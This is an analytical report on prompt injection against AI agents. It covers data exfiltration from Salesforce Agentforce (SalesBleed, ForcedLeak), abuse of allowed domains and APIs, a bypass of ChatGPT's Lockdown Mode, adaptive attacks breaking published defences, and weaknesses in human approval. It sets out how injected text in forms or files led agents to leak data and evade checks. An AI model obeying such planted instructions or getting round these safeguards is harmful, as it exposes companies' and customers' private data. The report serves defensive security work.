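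*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026), which quotes Zenity's report, says the data left through domain-name lookups. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026), an account on the Russian site SecurityLab, describes the browser requesting the image from the attacker's server. These are probably two stages of the same event, since a browser has to look up a server's domain name before it can request anything from that server. According to Antipov, the redaction mishandled some domain endings and character sequences.

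Agentforce could also tell the employee that it had blocked the content after the data had left, which would have given the employee little reason to report anything. Antipov mentions a similar flaw in Kiro, a coding tool, where data could reach an attacker's server before the user pressed the button to allow it. A check on outgoing data has to finish before the request starts, which is easy to get wrong when the interface loads content as the model writes it.

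In Zenity's demonstration, the injection extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses. According to the report, it "could have asked for anything" that the agent's query tool could reach. The planted record also stayed in the table of leads, so any later request about that lead could trigger the injection again.

The attack could also leak data through Slack's link previews. A third flaw let the agent reply in Slack threads without anyone's approval and without showing who had prompted the reply, so an outsider could use it to send phishing messages that colleagues would probably trust.

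Zenity reported the flaws on 1 June. Salesforce fully fixed the way around its link redaction 78 days later, on 18 August, according to Poireault. The Slack problems took longer to fix. According to *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026), a Japanese account of the case, Zenity confirmed on 20 August that posts identified the person behind them, and only on 21 September that the agent needed the user's approval before posting. The account reports no sign that criminals had used the attack.

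The link redaction was the last of several boundaries that could have stopped the leak. Salesforce stored a stranger's text as an ordinary customer record, and the agent read it in a context where it could also query accounts. If the agent could have opened only the lead it was working on, the attacker would have got back little more than the form's text. Showing answers without outside images would have closed the browser exit without relying on redaction, though the Slack previews would have needed a separate rule.

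### An expired domain

ForcedLeak, which Noma Security disclosed in September 2025, had used the same form against the same product a year earlier, and it also sent the data out in an image URL. Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, notes that Salesforce already had a content security policy meant to prevent this. But one domain on the policy's list of allowed domains had expired, and Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025) explains that an attacker could acquire it. The browser then applied the list correctly and sent the data to the domain's new owner.

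According to Information Security Buzz, Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and Salesforce fixed it by 8 September, partly by tightening its rules about trusted addresses. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, passed on Noma's advice to enforce Trusted URLs. The advice was sensible at the time, but SalesBleed got past that control the following year.

| | ForcedLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|
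| Way in | Public Web-to-Lead form | Public Web-to-Lead form |
| Exit | An image on the employee's screen | An image on the employee's screen, and link previews in Slack |
| State of the list | Contained a domain that anyone could buy | No bad entry needed |
| State of the check | Worked as designed | Misread some addresses |
| What would have prevented it | Removing the domain when it expired | Showing no outside images or link previews |

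Between the two, in April 2026, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) recorded that Capsule Security had used public forms to get company data out of both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both vendors issued patches. So three research teams got data out of Agentforce with injections within about a year. The fixes reported for ForcedLeak and SalesBleed all concern exits and what the agent may post, which suggests that strangers' text still reaches the agent. A customer should expect somebody to find another exit, and should limit which records the agent can open in the meantime.

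### Allowed addresses that strangers share

Buying an expired domain takes some luck. Often an attacker can simply open an account at a destination that the company allows.

In 2025, the sandbox where Anthropic's Claude runs code could by default connect to sites that distribute software packages and to a few other addresses, including Anthropic's own API. In October of that year, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an injection could make the code upload a user's files through that API to the attacker's Anthropic account, connecting only to approved addresses. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor used the same API to get files out of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

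Some agents need the provider's address to reach their model, so it can't always be removed from the list. The company's account and the attacker's are both reached at that address, so a list of addresses can't separate them, and requests have to be checked by account. A proxy can do this by replacing any key the code supplies with the company's own, so that uploaded files can only end up in the company's account. In sandboxes that it runs, the provider can refuse requests made with another customer's key.

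The same problem affects cloud storage, code-hosting sites and any other service where customers share an address, as well as services that forward requests.

| Allowed destination | Who else can receive data there |
|---|---|
| A domain that has expired | Whoever registers it next |
| A model provider's interface | Anyone with an account at that provider |
| A cloud storage service | Anyone who rents space on it |
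| A service that fetches pages for others | The owner of any page it will fetch |
| A chat channel shared with a partner firm | Every member, including people the partner adds later |

The fourth row describes EchoLeak, which used a Microsoft Teams service on an approved domain. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports a similar case from 2026. In one of the ReLeak attacks, the browser's request for an image reached the attacker's server through Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

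An allowed destination is only as safe as the people who can receive data there. Before adding one, the company should work out who those people are and name an employee to remove the entry when nobody needs it or the domain changes hands. This is manageable for ten destinations but close to impossible for several hundred that developers have added one at a time, so the first step for many companies is to find out which entries their agents have used in the past month and delete the rest.

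### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

A company can't put a proxy around an assistant that runs entirely on the vendor's machines, so only the vendor can close the exits. OpenAI began to offer this in February 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) says the setting is for a small group, such as executives and security teams, and that most users don't need it. Lockdown Mode was first available on enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and OpenAI extended it to personal and self-serve business accounts in June.

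The mode doesn't ask the model to be careful. It switches features off, or replaces them with versions that can't contact outside servers. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page, gave this scope in late October 2026:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, which may be out of date |
| Images | May not appear in ordinary answers, and ChatGPT may not fetch them from the web |
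| Deep Research and Agent Mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off, though users can still upload files themselves |
| Connected apps, on personal and self-serve business accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections |
| Connected apps, in workspaces that a company manages | Whatever the administrator allows |
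| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Network access unchanged |

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, thought the mode looked "really good" and related it to the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The mode targets only the last of these. OpenAI says that planted text in an uploaded file or a stored page can still make an answer wrong.

For a company, the row about managed workspaces matters most. Turning the mode on there doesn't disable every app, so an administrator who assumes it does may leave the mailbox and the shared chat channel connected. OpenAI suggests judging each action by who can see its effect. It advises against using untrusted apps at all, and against making changes through trusted apps unless the administrator can confirm that no attacker will see the result. Reading from a trusted app is less likely to leak data itself, but it gives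 an injection more data to steal. By this standard, the sales assistant could update an internal customer record, with some caution, but shouldn't post in the channel shared with the partner firm.

Two other gaps are easy to miss. Users with personal and self-serve business accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat, for instance when they need a live web page. Developers who use Codex have to restrict its network access separately, by choosing which domains and request types to allow. OpenAI labels this network access feature "Elevated Risk". The domain list matters more than the request types, because read-only requests can leak data too.

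Lockdown Mode has also had a vulnerability. When ChatGPT previews a web page it has written, it uses a sandbox that is supposed to block contact with outside servers unless the user agrees. The security company Check Point found that a preview could open a window outside the sandbox, where the mode's restrictions no longer applied. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that in the desktop application this could leak a conversation without the user clicking anything. An attacker could deliver the page through a crafted prompt, a shared chat or a customised version of ChatGPT.

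OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026. The application had intercepted the usual way of opening a window but left the underlying permission on, so a page that avoided the interception could still open one. Like link redaction, the interception covered only the cases its developers had thought of. Turning off the permission would have stopped the preview from opening a window by any method.

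## How well do these defences do in tests?

Check Point found the gap in Lockdown Mode by deliberately looking for one. For most published scores of prompt-injection defences, researchers instead run a ready-made list of attacks and count how many succeed. These scores are a poor guide to what an attacker could do after studying the defence.

### AgentDojo and its fixed attacks

The standard list of test cases is part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated bank account, Slack workspace, office with mail and a calendar, and travel service. To attack the agent, it plants text in something the agent will read during a task. Pairing the users' tasks with attackers' goals produces 629 security cases. In one, the user asks about the appointments on a certain day, and a calendar entry for that day contains instructions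 to forward a security code from the user's mail to a stranger and then delete the email.

Researchers report two numbers. The *attack success rate* is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. *Utility* is the share of users' tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack. The attack success rate needs to be read alongside utility, because an agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt add that a run will also show no violation, whatever the defence, if the agent never attempts a consequential action.

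The 629 cases are older than most of the defences tested on them, whereas a real attacker can read about a defence and write new text to get around it. Narisetty and colleagues say such an *adaptive* attacker might try to get past a policy check by optimising the planted text against the deployed system, forging the marks that show where data came from, or talking the user into approving the action.

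Test results for spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, show how misleading a fixed list of attacks can be. *APEX* (2026) presents a new defence and also re-tests eight older ones on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model. On AgentDojo, 17.0% of attacks succeeded without a defence, and 0.16% (one in 629) succeeded with spotlighting. On part of another benchmark, the Agent Security Bench (ASB), 51.1% succeeded despite spotlighting.

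### Filters and trained models against attackers who adapt

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Jia and colleagues had similar results against two defences that retrain the model. Narisetty and colleagues compiled the figures below.

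| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text for injections | Above 90% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's instructions | 96% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to expect instructions and data in separate places | 80–100% |
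| SecAlign | An earlier form of MetaSecAlign's training | 46% on one benchmark, 88% on another |

Human testers got through 100% of the time.

The detector Attention Tracker had a perfect score on standard benchmarks for telling injections from harmless text. On a different set it missed 69% of the injections, and it missed all of them once the attackers changed the few characters that separate the planted text from the surrounding document. Its benchmark performance didn't carry over to text written with the detector in mind.

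Some of these attacks are harder to carry out against a company than against a research model. Jia and colleagues used GCG, which searches for effective attack strings using the model's weights, and nobody outside the provider has those for a rented model. The results from human testers are a better guide to how well a defence would protect a company that rents its model.

Filters are still useful. Most of the injections that Google found on the public web were crude, and a filter that stops known phrasings will stop many of them with little overhead. Narisetty and colleagues also keep filters as one layer among several. But the test results show that a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is not an upper limit on what a determined attacker can achieve.

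### What persistence buys

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, now an old model, show that an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed. The security company Gray Swan ran adaptive attacks on the model as a coding agent. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

If every try had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries would be

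1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If the tries were independent, a 4.7% chance of success on each would give a 38% chance of at least one success in ten tries and 99% in a hundred. The measured rate for a hundred tries was only 63.0%, so the tries were not independent, probably because some situations are much harder to exploit than others. The data fit well with a simple model in which 37% of the situations can never be exploited and each try at the others has a 7.5% chance of success.

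| Tries | Measured | All tries independent | 37% of situations never give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

Other mixtures would fit three data points too, so the 37% shouldn't be taken literally. But the pattern matters for the sales assistant, because its enquiry form accepts unlimited submissions. An attacker who submits a hundred forms may fail every time if the assistant is in one of the hard situations, but otherwise at least one is nearly certain to succeed. The company can't easily tell which case applies without submitting a hundred forms itself.

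### Are newer models robust enough?

Models have improved a lot since Opus 4.5. Adaptive attacks on a coding agent succeeded 0.41% of the time with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and 2.09% of the time with Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's system card (the test report that accompanies a model). Anthropic says Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with looser safeguards, had the best result until then on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark.

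TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's figures for two kinds of attack. Direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. When the attacker's instructions were in an email, a web page or a tool's reply, the average success rate was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the other two versions of GPT-5.6. An office assistant mostly faces this second kind. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, from September, as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies have released newer models since, so today's rates may well be lower than any of these.

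Resistance in the model is arguably nearly good enough. It doesn't stop the company's legitimate tasks and needs no policies. It also covers harms that a policy check can't detect, such as a false summary. If strangers send the sales assistant 40 injected enquiries a month, one or two would work each month at a 3.77% success rate, and about one every six months at 0.41%. For an assistant whose worst possible action is to misfile an enquiry, the lower rate is probably acceptable, and an elaborate enforcement system would be a waste of money.

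The case is weaker for an assistant that can email contracts, because one successful attack in six months could still expose all of them. The rates also cover attempts of average quality in test environments that the providers chose, and a company's own tool setup may be easier to attack than average. If Fable 5's 0.41% is a rate per attempt, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The Opus 4.5 figures suggest that the true chance would be lower, but probably not close to zero.

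OpenAI generated its direct attacks with GPT-Red, an attacking model it trained by self-play. A model trained against one attacker tends to do best against that attacker, so the 0.05% may make the tested model look more resistant than it is. OpenAI has said that injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Many companies don't use the best models for everything. A cheap model is the natural choice for reading hundreds of forms a day, but it can be far easier to attack. On ASB, 59.8% of attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Flash with no defences succeeded.

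### Enforcement outside the model

The two most widely tested systems that enforce rules outside the model are CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from, and Progent, which checks tool calls against a list of rules. In its developers' tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens. On the same benchmark, Progent reduced the rate of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%.

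*APEX* ran every test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which allows a comparison on a single model. Utility here is the share of tasks completed when there is no attack.

| Defence | AgentDojo: utility | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | ASB: utility | ASB: attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 17.0% | 88.2% | 59.8% |
| Spotlighting | 94.8% | 0.2% | 92.2% | 51.1% |
| CaMeL | 76.3% | 1.1% | 88.2% | 13.8% |
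| Progent | 87.6% | 0.6% | 52.9% | 14.3% |
| APEX | 86.6% | 0% | 90.2% | 0% |

The defences are almost impossible to tell apart by their AgentDojo results. Attacks succeeded in seven of 629 cases against CaMeL (1.1%) and four against Progent (0.6%). Anyone choosing by these results alone would pick spotlighting, which is free, but Nasr and colleagues broke it almost every time. ASB is a harder test because the agent's toolbox contains the attacker's tools as well as the ones it needs.

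The loss of utility also varies between benchmarks. CaMeL lost 12 points on AgentDojo and none on ASB, while Progent lost one point on AgentDojo and 35 on ASB. A company can't use either benchmark to predict how much utility a defence will take away, because that depends on how well the rules fit the company's tasks.

Before the agent reads anything untrusted, APEX has a model turn the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and where each argument may come from. When the agent proposes an action, APEX reconstructs each argument from the tool results that the contract names and rejects the action if it can't. It also plants decoys, which are unique made-up values placed where a normal run would never pick them up. If a decoy turns up in a proposed email, the agent must have drawn on text that the task gave it no reason to use. On ASB the contract provides nearly all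 the protection, since 57.6% of the attacks succeeded without it. On another benchmark, made up of poisoned MCP tools, 6.5% of the attacks succeeded without the decoys.

The developers also ran an adaptive attack with AutoDojo, a program that keeps rewriting the planted text until the agent makes the malicious call. They ran it on the part of ASB where the method applies.

| Defence | Original attacks | Adaptive attacks |
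|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 86.3% |
| MELON, which checks whether the agent is still following the user's task | 12.5% | 29.5% |
| CaMeL | 10.8% | 26.3% |
| APEX | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL's result is surprising because its program is fixed before the agent reads anything, and better wording in a tool result shouldn't be able to add a step. The APEX team may have given it loose policies, or ASB may count outcomes that CaMeL was never meant to prevent as successful attacks. Enforcement outside the model is only as strict as its configuration, and researchers have little reason to tune a rival's system well.

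The undefended agent completed the user's own task in 97% of the adaptive cases, up from 83%. The better attacks were therefore also harder to notice, since a salesperson would still have got the reply they asked for.

No attack succeeded against APEX in 629 cases, so the true rate is below about 0.5% with 95% confidence (3 ÷ 629). As with the other defences' zero results, this applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. The contract also depends on a model's interpretation of the user's request. It can't fully express requests that let outside text decide what to do, such as carrying out the to-do list in an email, and it doesn't cover harm that the task itself permits, as when an attacker writes the thread that the agent has to answer.

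### Progent on a small model

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an attack aimed at its weakest part, the language model that writes and revises the rules. They described the malicious action as a routine step the user had already authorised, to get the model to add it to the rules. Progent's developers had tried similar attacks with GPT-4o and reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%, even with a simulated user who approved everything.

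The new test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to act as the agent and to write the rules. It covered eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments, and the researchers ran it three times.

| | No defence | Progent | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed: banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attacks that succeed: Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attacks that succeed: office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
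| **Average** | **25.8%** | **4.2%** | **2.6%** |
| Tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but this is weak evidence that it would withstand a capable attacker. The adaptive attack did worse than the ordinary one, which suggests a poor attack as much as a good defence. Narisetty and colleagues think that presenting the instruction as routine made it less forceful, so the agent itself was less likely to follow it. They tried only one hand-written template and didn't optimise the text automatically. They also didn't try to reach the attacker's goal using only tool calls that the rules already allowed, which an attacker who understood Progent would probably do.

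The office tasks don't show whether Progent improves security, because the small model read the planted instructions, ignored them and answered the user's question with or without it. Without these tasks, the averages are 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%, and the overall pattern is the same. However, all the results come from sixteen user tasks, and the researchers work at LaunchSafe, which builds its own products on this kind of enforcement.

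Progent needed about fifteen times as many model calls per task because of the rule-writing. Task completion in the office environment fell from 56.3% to 28.5%, with no security gain, because no attack there had ever worked. Completion in banking didn't change. Much of the drop in the office environment probably came from a 7-billion-parameter model writing bad rules, since Progent lost only one point of utility on AgentDojo with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both the extra model calls and the drop in completion should be much smaller for the sales assistant, because developers can write most of its rules in advance.

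Tests on a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, point to the same weakness. AgentDyn replaces AgentDojo's fixed tasks with open-ended ones that change as the agent works. Its developers re-tested Progent, CaMeL and a third system, DRIFT, and found that the systems had trouble assigning the right policy to realistic tasks and blocked legitimate steps.

### Giving the attacker the model

All the scores so far reflect both the strength of the enforcement and the model's own resistance to planted instructions. Kim and colleagues separated the two when they tested Flowsh, the shell that tracks what each command reads and checks its effects against labels. As soon as planted text reached the model, they gave the attacker full control of everything the model produced. The results therefore don't depend on how persuasive the text was, and better models or cleverer phrasing won't make them out of date.

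One evaluation used 17 office tasks, such as planning a week or sorting software issues, and 19 attacks on them. Each ran three times with GPT-6.2 Sol, once with a simulated approver who never makes a mistake and once with no approver.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed, with approver | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed alone | Attacks that succeed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
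| Sandbox like those of current coding agents | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| Labels on the agent's context only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

Without the approver, Flowsh stopped all 40 attacks that reached the model but completed only 30 of its 51 runs. It completed all 24 runs that did not involve both untrusted text and private data. Of the 27 that did, it completed 6 alone and 21 with the approver, who had to answer about 2.5 requests per completed task.

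Drafting a reply to a stranger using terms from other customers' contracts is one of those difficult tasks. The sales assistant would therefore probably face nearly the full drawbacks of label-based enforcement, while they would hardly affect an assistant that only summarises public web pages or only handles internal documents. Splitting the sales assistant first would reduce the drawbacks, since neither part would then need both outside content and internal documents.

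The least realistic part of the test is the approver, who never makes a mistake. Even the sandbox that allows everything stopped every attack when that approver checked its commands. Real people do worse, and they get worse as they handle more requests. In 39 of 45 attack runs, Flowsh's first request for approval concerned the attack, so the approver had not already clicked through harmless ones. Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether real employees would make the right choice in that situation.

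Flowsh adds far less overhead than Progent did on the small model. With Flowsh, the office tasks took 22 to 25% longer and used about 50% more tokens. A single command took between 0.4 and 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in a plain sandbox, but the delay is noticeable only in tasks with hundreds of commands.

While others report attack counts, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that Conflux blocks any action that someone who influenced the agent lacked permission for. The proof assumes that the company's records of who influenced the agent are complete, its permissions are up to date, and the software follows the rule exactly. They also wrote a program that explores every possible behaviour of a simplified model of the defence, up to a set length. Unlike a benchmark, these methods cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But they apply only to the rule and the simplified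 model, so a bug in the real software could still let an attack through. Since the AgentDojo runs only read data, there is no figure yet for how much legitimate work Conflux would block.

### What a company's own tests can find

Companies can test their assistants' defences with several services that generate attacks automatically. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated these services on ten open-source agent applications, including an email assistant, a trading agent and an online shop. It defined 46 violations for the services to try to bring about, such as leaking a client's contract details into a group chat. Separate code checked whether each violation had happened, because an agent may report a leak that didn't occur.

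| Service | Successful runs out of 138 | Violations found out of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | 35 | 15 |
| Dreadnode | 35 | 15 |
| Promptfoo | 35 | 14 |
| DeepTeam | 29 | 12 |
| All four together | 134 of 552 | 18 |

The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are small and old by late-2026 standards, yet three in four attack runs failed. That could mean that the applications resisted or that the services weren't very good at attacking them. Nobody knows which explains the 28 violations that no service achieved. Where the attack had to arrive through outside content, each run allowed only one injection, and the Opus 4.5 figures show how much an attacker gains from 99 more attempts.

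A clean report from one service is therefore weak evidence that a system is secure. A company that had used only DeepTeam would have missed six violations that were known to be possible. Four of the 18 violations occurred only once in twelve runs, and three runs will miss a violation with a one-in-twelve chance of occurring 77% of the time. Running more tests is practical, since an average run took between 68 and 133 seconds, depending on the service. A hundred attempts at the same violation would take less than four hours.

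A company can also use the idea from the Flowsh tests and test its defences without a model. For the sales assistant, a developer would write a short script that simulates a fully hijacked worker and requests the worst calls its tools allow, such as sending a contract to an unknown address, searching another salesperson's accounts, or posting in the partner's channel. The policy check should reject every request. The script needs no injected text, gives the same result each time, and can be rerun whenever somebody changes a tool or a rule.

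## What gets through even when every boundary works?

A policy check that rejects every call in such a script can still let an attacker succeed. It compares each call with labels, permissions and rules, so it allows a harmful call when somebody attached the wrong label or when the rules permit the harm, both of which happen in ordinary office work.

### Labels that start out wrong

Before software can track data, someone has to decide who wrote that data and label it accordingly. Narisetty and colleagues found this step under-specified in every system they surveyed. If the label is wrong, the software copies the mistake, without raising an error, to every value it derives from the data.

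If a salesperson copies an enquirer's message into the notes field of a customer account, software that trusts the whole account system labels the message as trusted. SalesBleed exploited much the same mistake. Treating every free-text field as untrusted prevents this mistake, but the worker then loses the salespeople's own notes, which are often the most informative part of an account.

Pasting causes the same problem in the chat window, because most of these systems treat whatever the user enters as trusted. A browser can notify the application when text is pasted, and the application can label the pasted text untrusted. It will sometimes mislabel text that the salesperson wrote in another window, but the only result is an unnecessary question.

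Developers also forget labels, and Microsoft's release of FIDES treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If the firm lookup has no label, any text it returns can steer the worker. If the contract store has no label, the contracts can leak. Microsoft lists this default as a limitation and has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted. They should count as both untrusted and private, because a forgotten label would then cause a blocked call that somebody would complain about. A company using the current release can get much the same protection with a few lines of code that stop the agent from starting while any tool lacks a label.

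### When a stranger's text has to decide

Correct labels don't help with a task that requires the assistant to act on what a stranger wrote. Suppose the salesperson says, "If the new enquiry asks for a meeting, book it." The software correctly labels the enquiry untrusted, a strict policy blocks the booking, and the assistant can't carry out a reasonable request.

Costa and colleagues define precisely which tasks avoid this problem. If *S*(*d*) is the set of action sequences that solve a task when the data is *d*, the task is *data independent* when

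⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, over all possible data *d*

A task is data independent if at least one sequence of actions completes it whatever the data contains. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data independent, because the agent can do it without reading them. The meeting request isn't, because the agent has to make a booking for some emails and do nothing for others.

Narisetty and colleagues call tasks like the meeting request the deepest open problem for these defences, because nobody has a principled account of which ones can be made secure. Strict enforcement prevents agents from completing many of them. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that writes its whole plan before any tool runs. A checker then rejects the plan if untrusted data could reach an action that requires trusted input. On AgentDojo, the checks cut the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%,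 mainly because legitimate tasks needed data from outsiders.

A company can do better by letting the enquirer choose only among options the company would accept. For the meeting, the enquirer could pick any free half-hour in the next ten working days. With 16 half-hours a day, there are at most 160 choices, or about 7.3 bits. Ordinary code creates the calendar entry with a fixed title, no links and no other guests, and allows one booking per enquirer. An attacker can still waste half an hour of a salesperson's time, but anyone can already do that by telephone.

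This approach fails when one of the choices would be expensive. If the assistant also paid suppliers, an attacker could put a different bank account on an invoice without hiding any instruction in it. The account number therefore has to come from a record the company has confirmed.

Permission has to come from the company as well. Kubectl-ai, one of the applications Zhou and colleagues tested, manages clusters of servers. It has to use event messages to diagnose faults, but must never treat them as permission to change access rights. Similarly, a customer's enquiry is good evidence of what they want, but it doesn't show that the company has agreed to a discount.

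### One email and the rest of the session

*APEX* points out that labels can get lost as a model transforms the values they belong to. FIDES avoids this by labelling the whole context, but this causes label creep, where one untrusted email restricts the rest of the session.

Microsoft's release keeps the restriction until the developer explicitly removes the untrusted text. The company is considering labels that apply to single messages, or that decay when the agent shortens its history. Letting labels decay would be safe only if the text and everything derived from it had left the context, because an injection doesn't become less effective over time.

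Starting a fresh context for each enquiry solves most of the problem for the sales assistant. It doesn't help when the salesperson asks which of this morning's enquiries conflict with existing contracts, because that task needs the enquiries and the contracts in the same context. In that case, the assistant has to stop or ask for approval.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on AgentDojo with o3-mini, an old OpenAI model, and counted the approvals each agent needed across all the tasks it completed.

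| Agent | Approvals | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Tracks labels and asks only when a call breaks a policy | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted text | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, which also plans around the policies | About 17 | 59.1% |

Labels thus add interruptions only compared with an agent that never asks for approval. Many commercial agents already ask before consequential actions, and labels let them ask less often. The gain from planning was larger with another model, o4-mini, where Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, although Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

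Prudentia is FIDES with a better-informed planner. It gives the model the label of its context and the policy on each tool, so the model can predict which calls will fail. Before the model opens a hidden text, it has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it will make afterwards. It can also ask the user to *endorse* the text, which relabels it as trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse it once instead of giving ten approvals.

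Endorsement also concentrates the risk, because all ten actions go ahead after the user reads the email once, and that reading is the only chance to notice an injection. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would catch malicious requests, so their figures measure interruptions and not human error. A salesperson could reasonably endorse a checklist from a colleague, but shouldn't be able to endorse a stranger's enquiry.

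### What people do with approval requests

Evidence from 2026 suggests that people who review an agent's permission requests catch few of the dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also commissioned an experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

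A classifier model blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers had refused only six of those, so having a person review the commands it allowed would have caught about one in twenty of its misses. Anthropic published the figures to justify making the classifier the default, and the testers had less to lose than real employees because they weren't working on their own projects. Even so, a company that relies on its salespeople to approve every email should expect them to miss a lot.

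The classifier isn't a complete defense either, because an attacker can study it. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked it with synthetic cases, and it still missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it. It is useful for reviewing calls that have already passed a check in ordinary code.

People might avoid the fatigue by setting rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved actions one by one, some relied on a model's review, and some first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money.

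The people who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the model. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was running. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, 133 had a person's approval. The study involved no attacker, but an injected action would reach the user through the same kind of approval request. A sales team's administrator should therefore settle most cases as "allow" or "never" and keep "ask" for the few that need judgement.

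The content of an approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents that work with files, and found that human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't show what the action would do. For example, a short command that starts a script looks routine, but approving it approves everything in the script.

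People seem to pay more attention when they're asked to approve something larger. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but they show that people read plans. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends showing whether an action can be undone. Kolluri and colleagues suggest displaying the data's labels and origin, which an attacker can't alter. A salesperson could then see that a draft contains a price from another customer's contract and is about to go to a stranger. Microsoft concedes that its approval requests don't yet explain this much.

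### Harm that breaks no rule

Suppose the worker may send one email per enquiry, only to the address on the form. An injection could still make it offer a 40% discount. The recipient is correct, the worker was supposed to send an email, and no secret has left the company. *APEX* doesn't cover such cases, and stopping them requires a task-specific rule.

For quotes, a company can write a rule in code that fills in the price from the price list, rejects any discount above a limit and inserts the price and discount into a fixed template, so the model never writes a number. The rule covers only promises the company has foreseen. A sentence in the covering text such as "we can usually match a competitor's offer" contains no number, but a customer may still hold the company to it.

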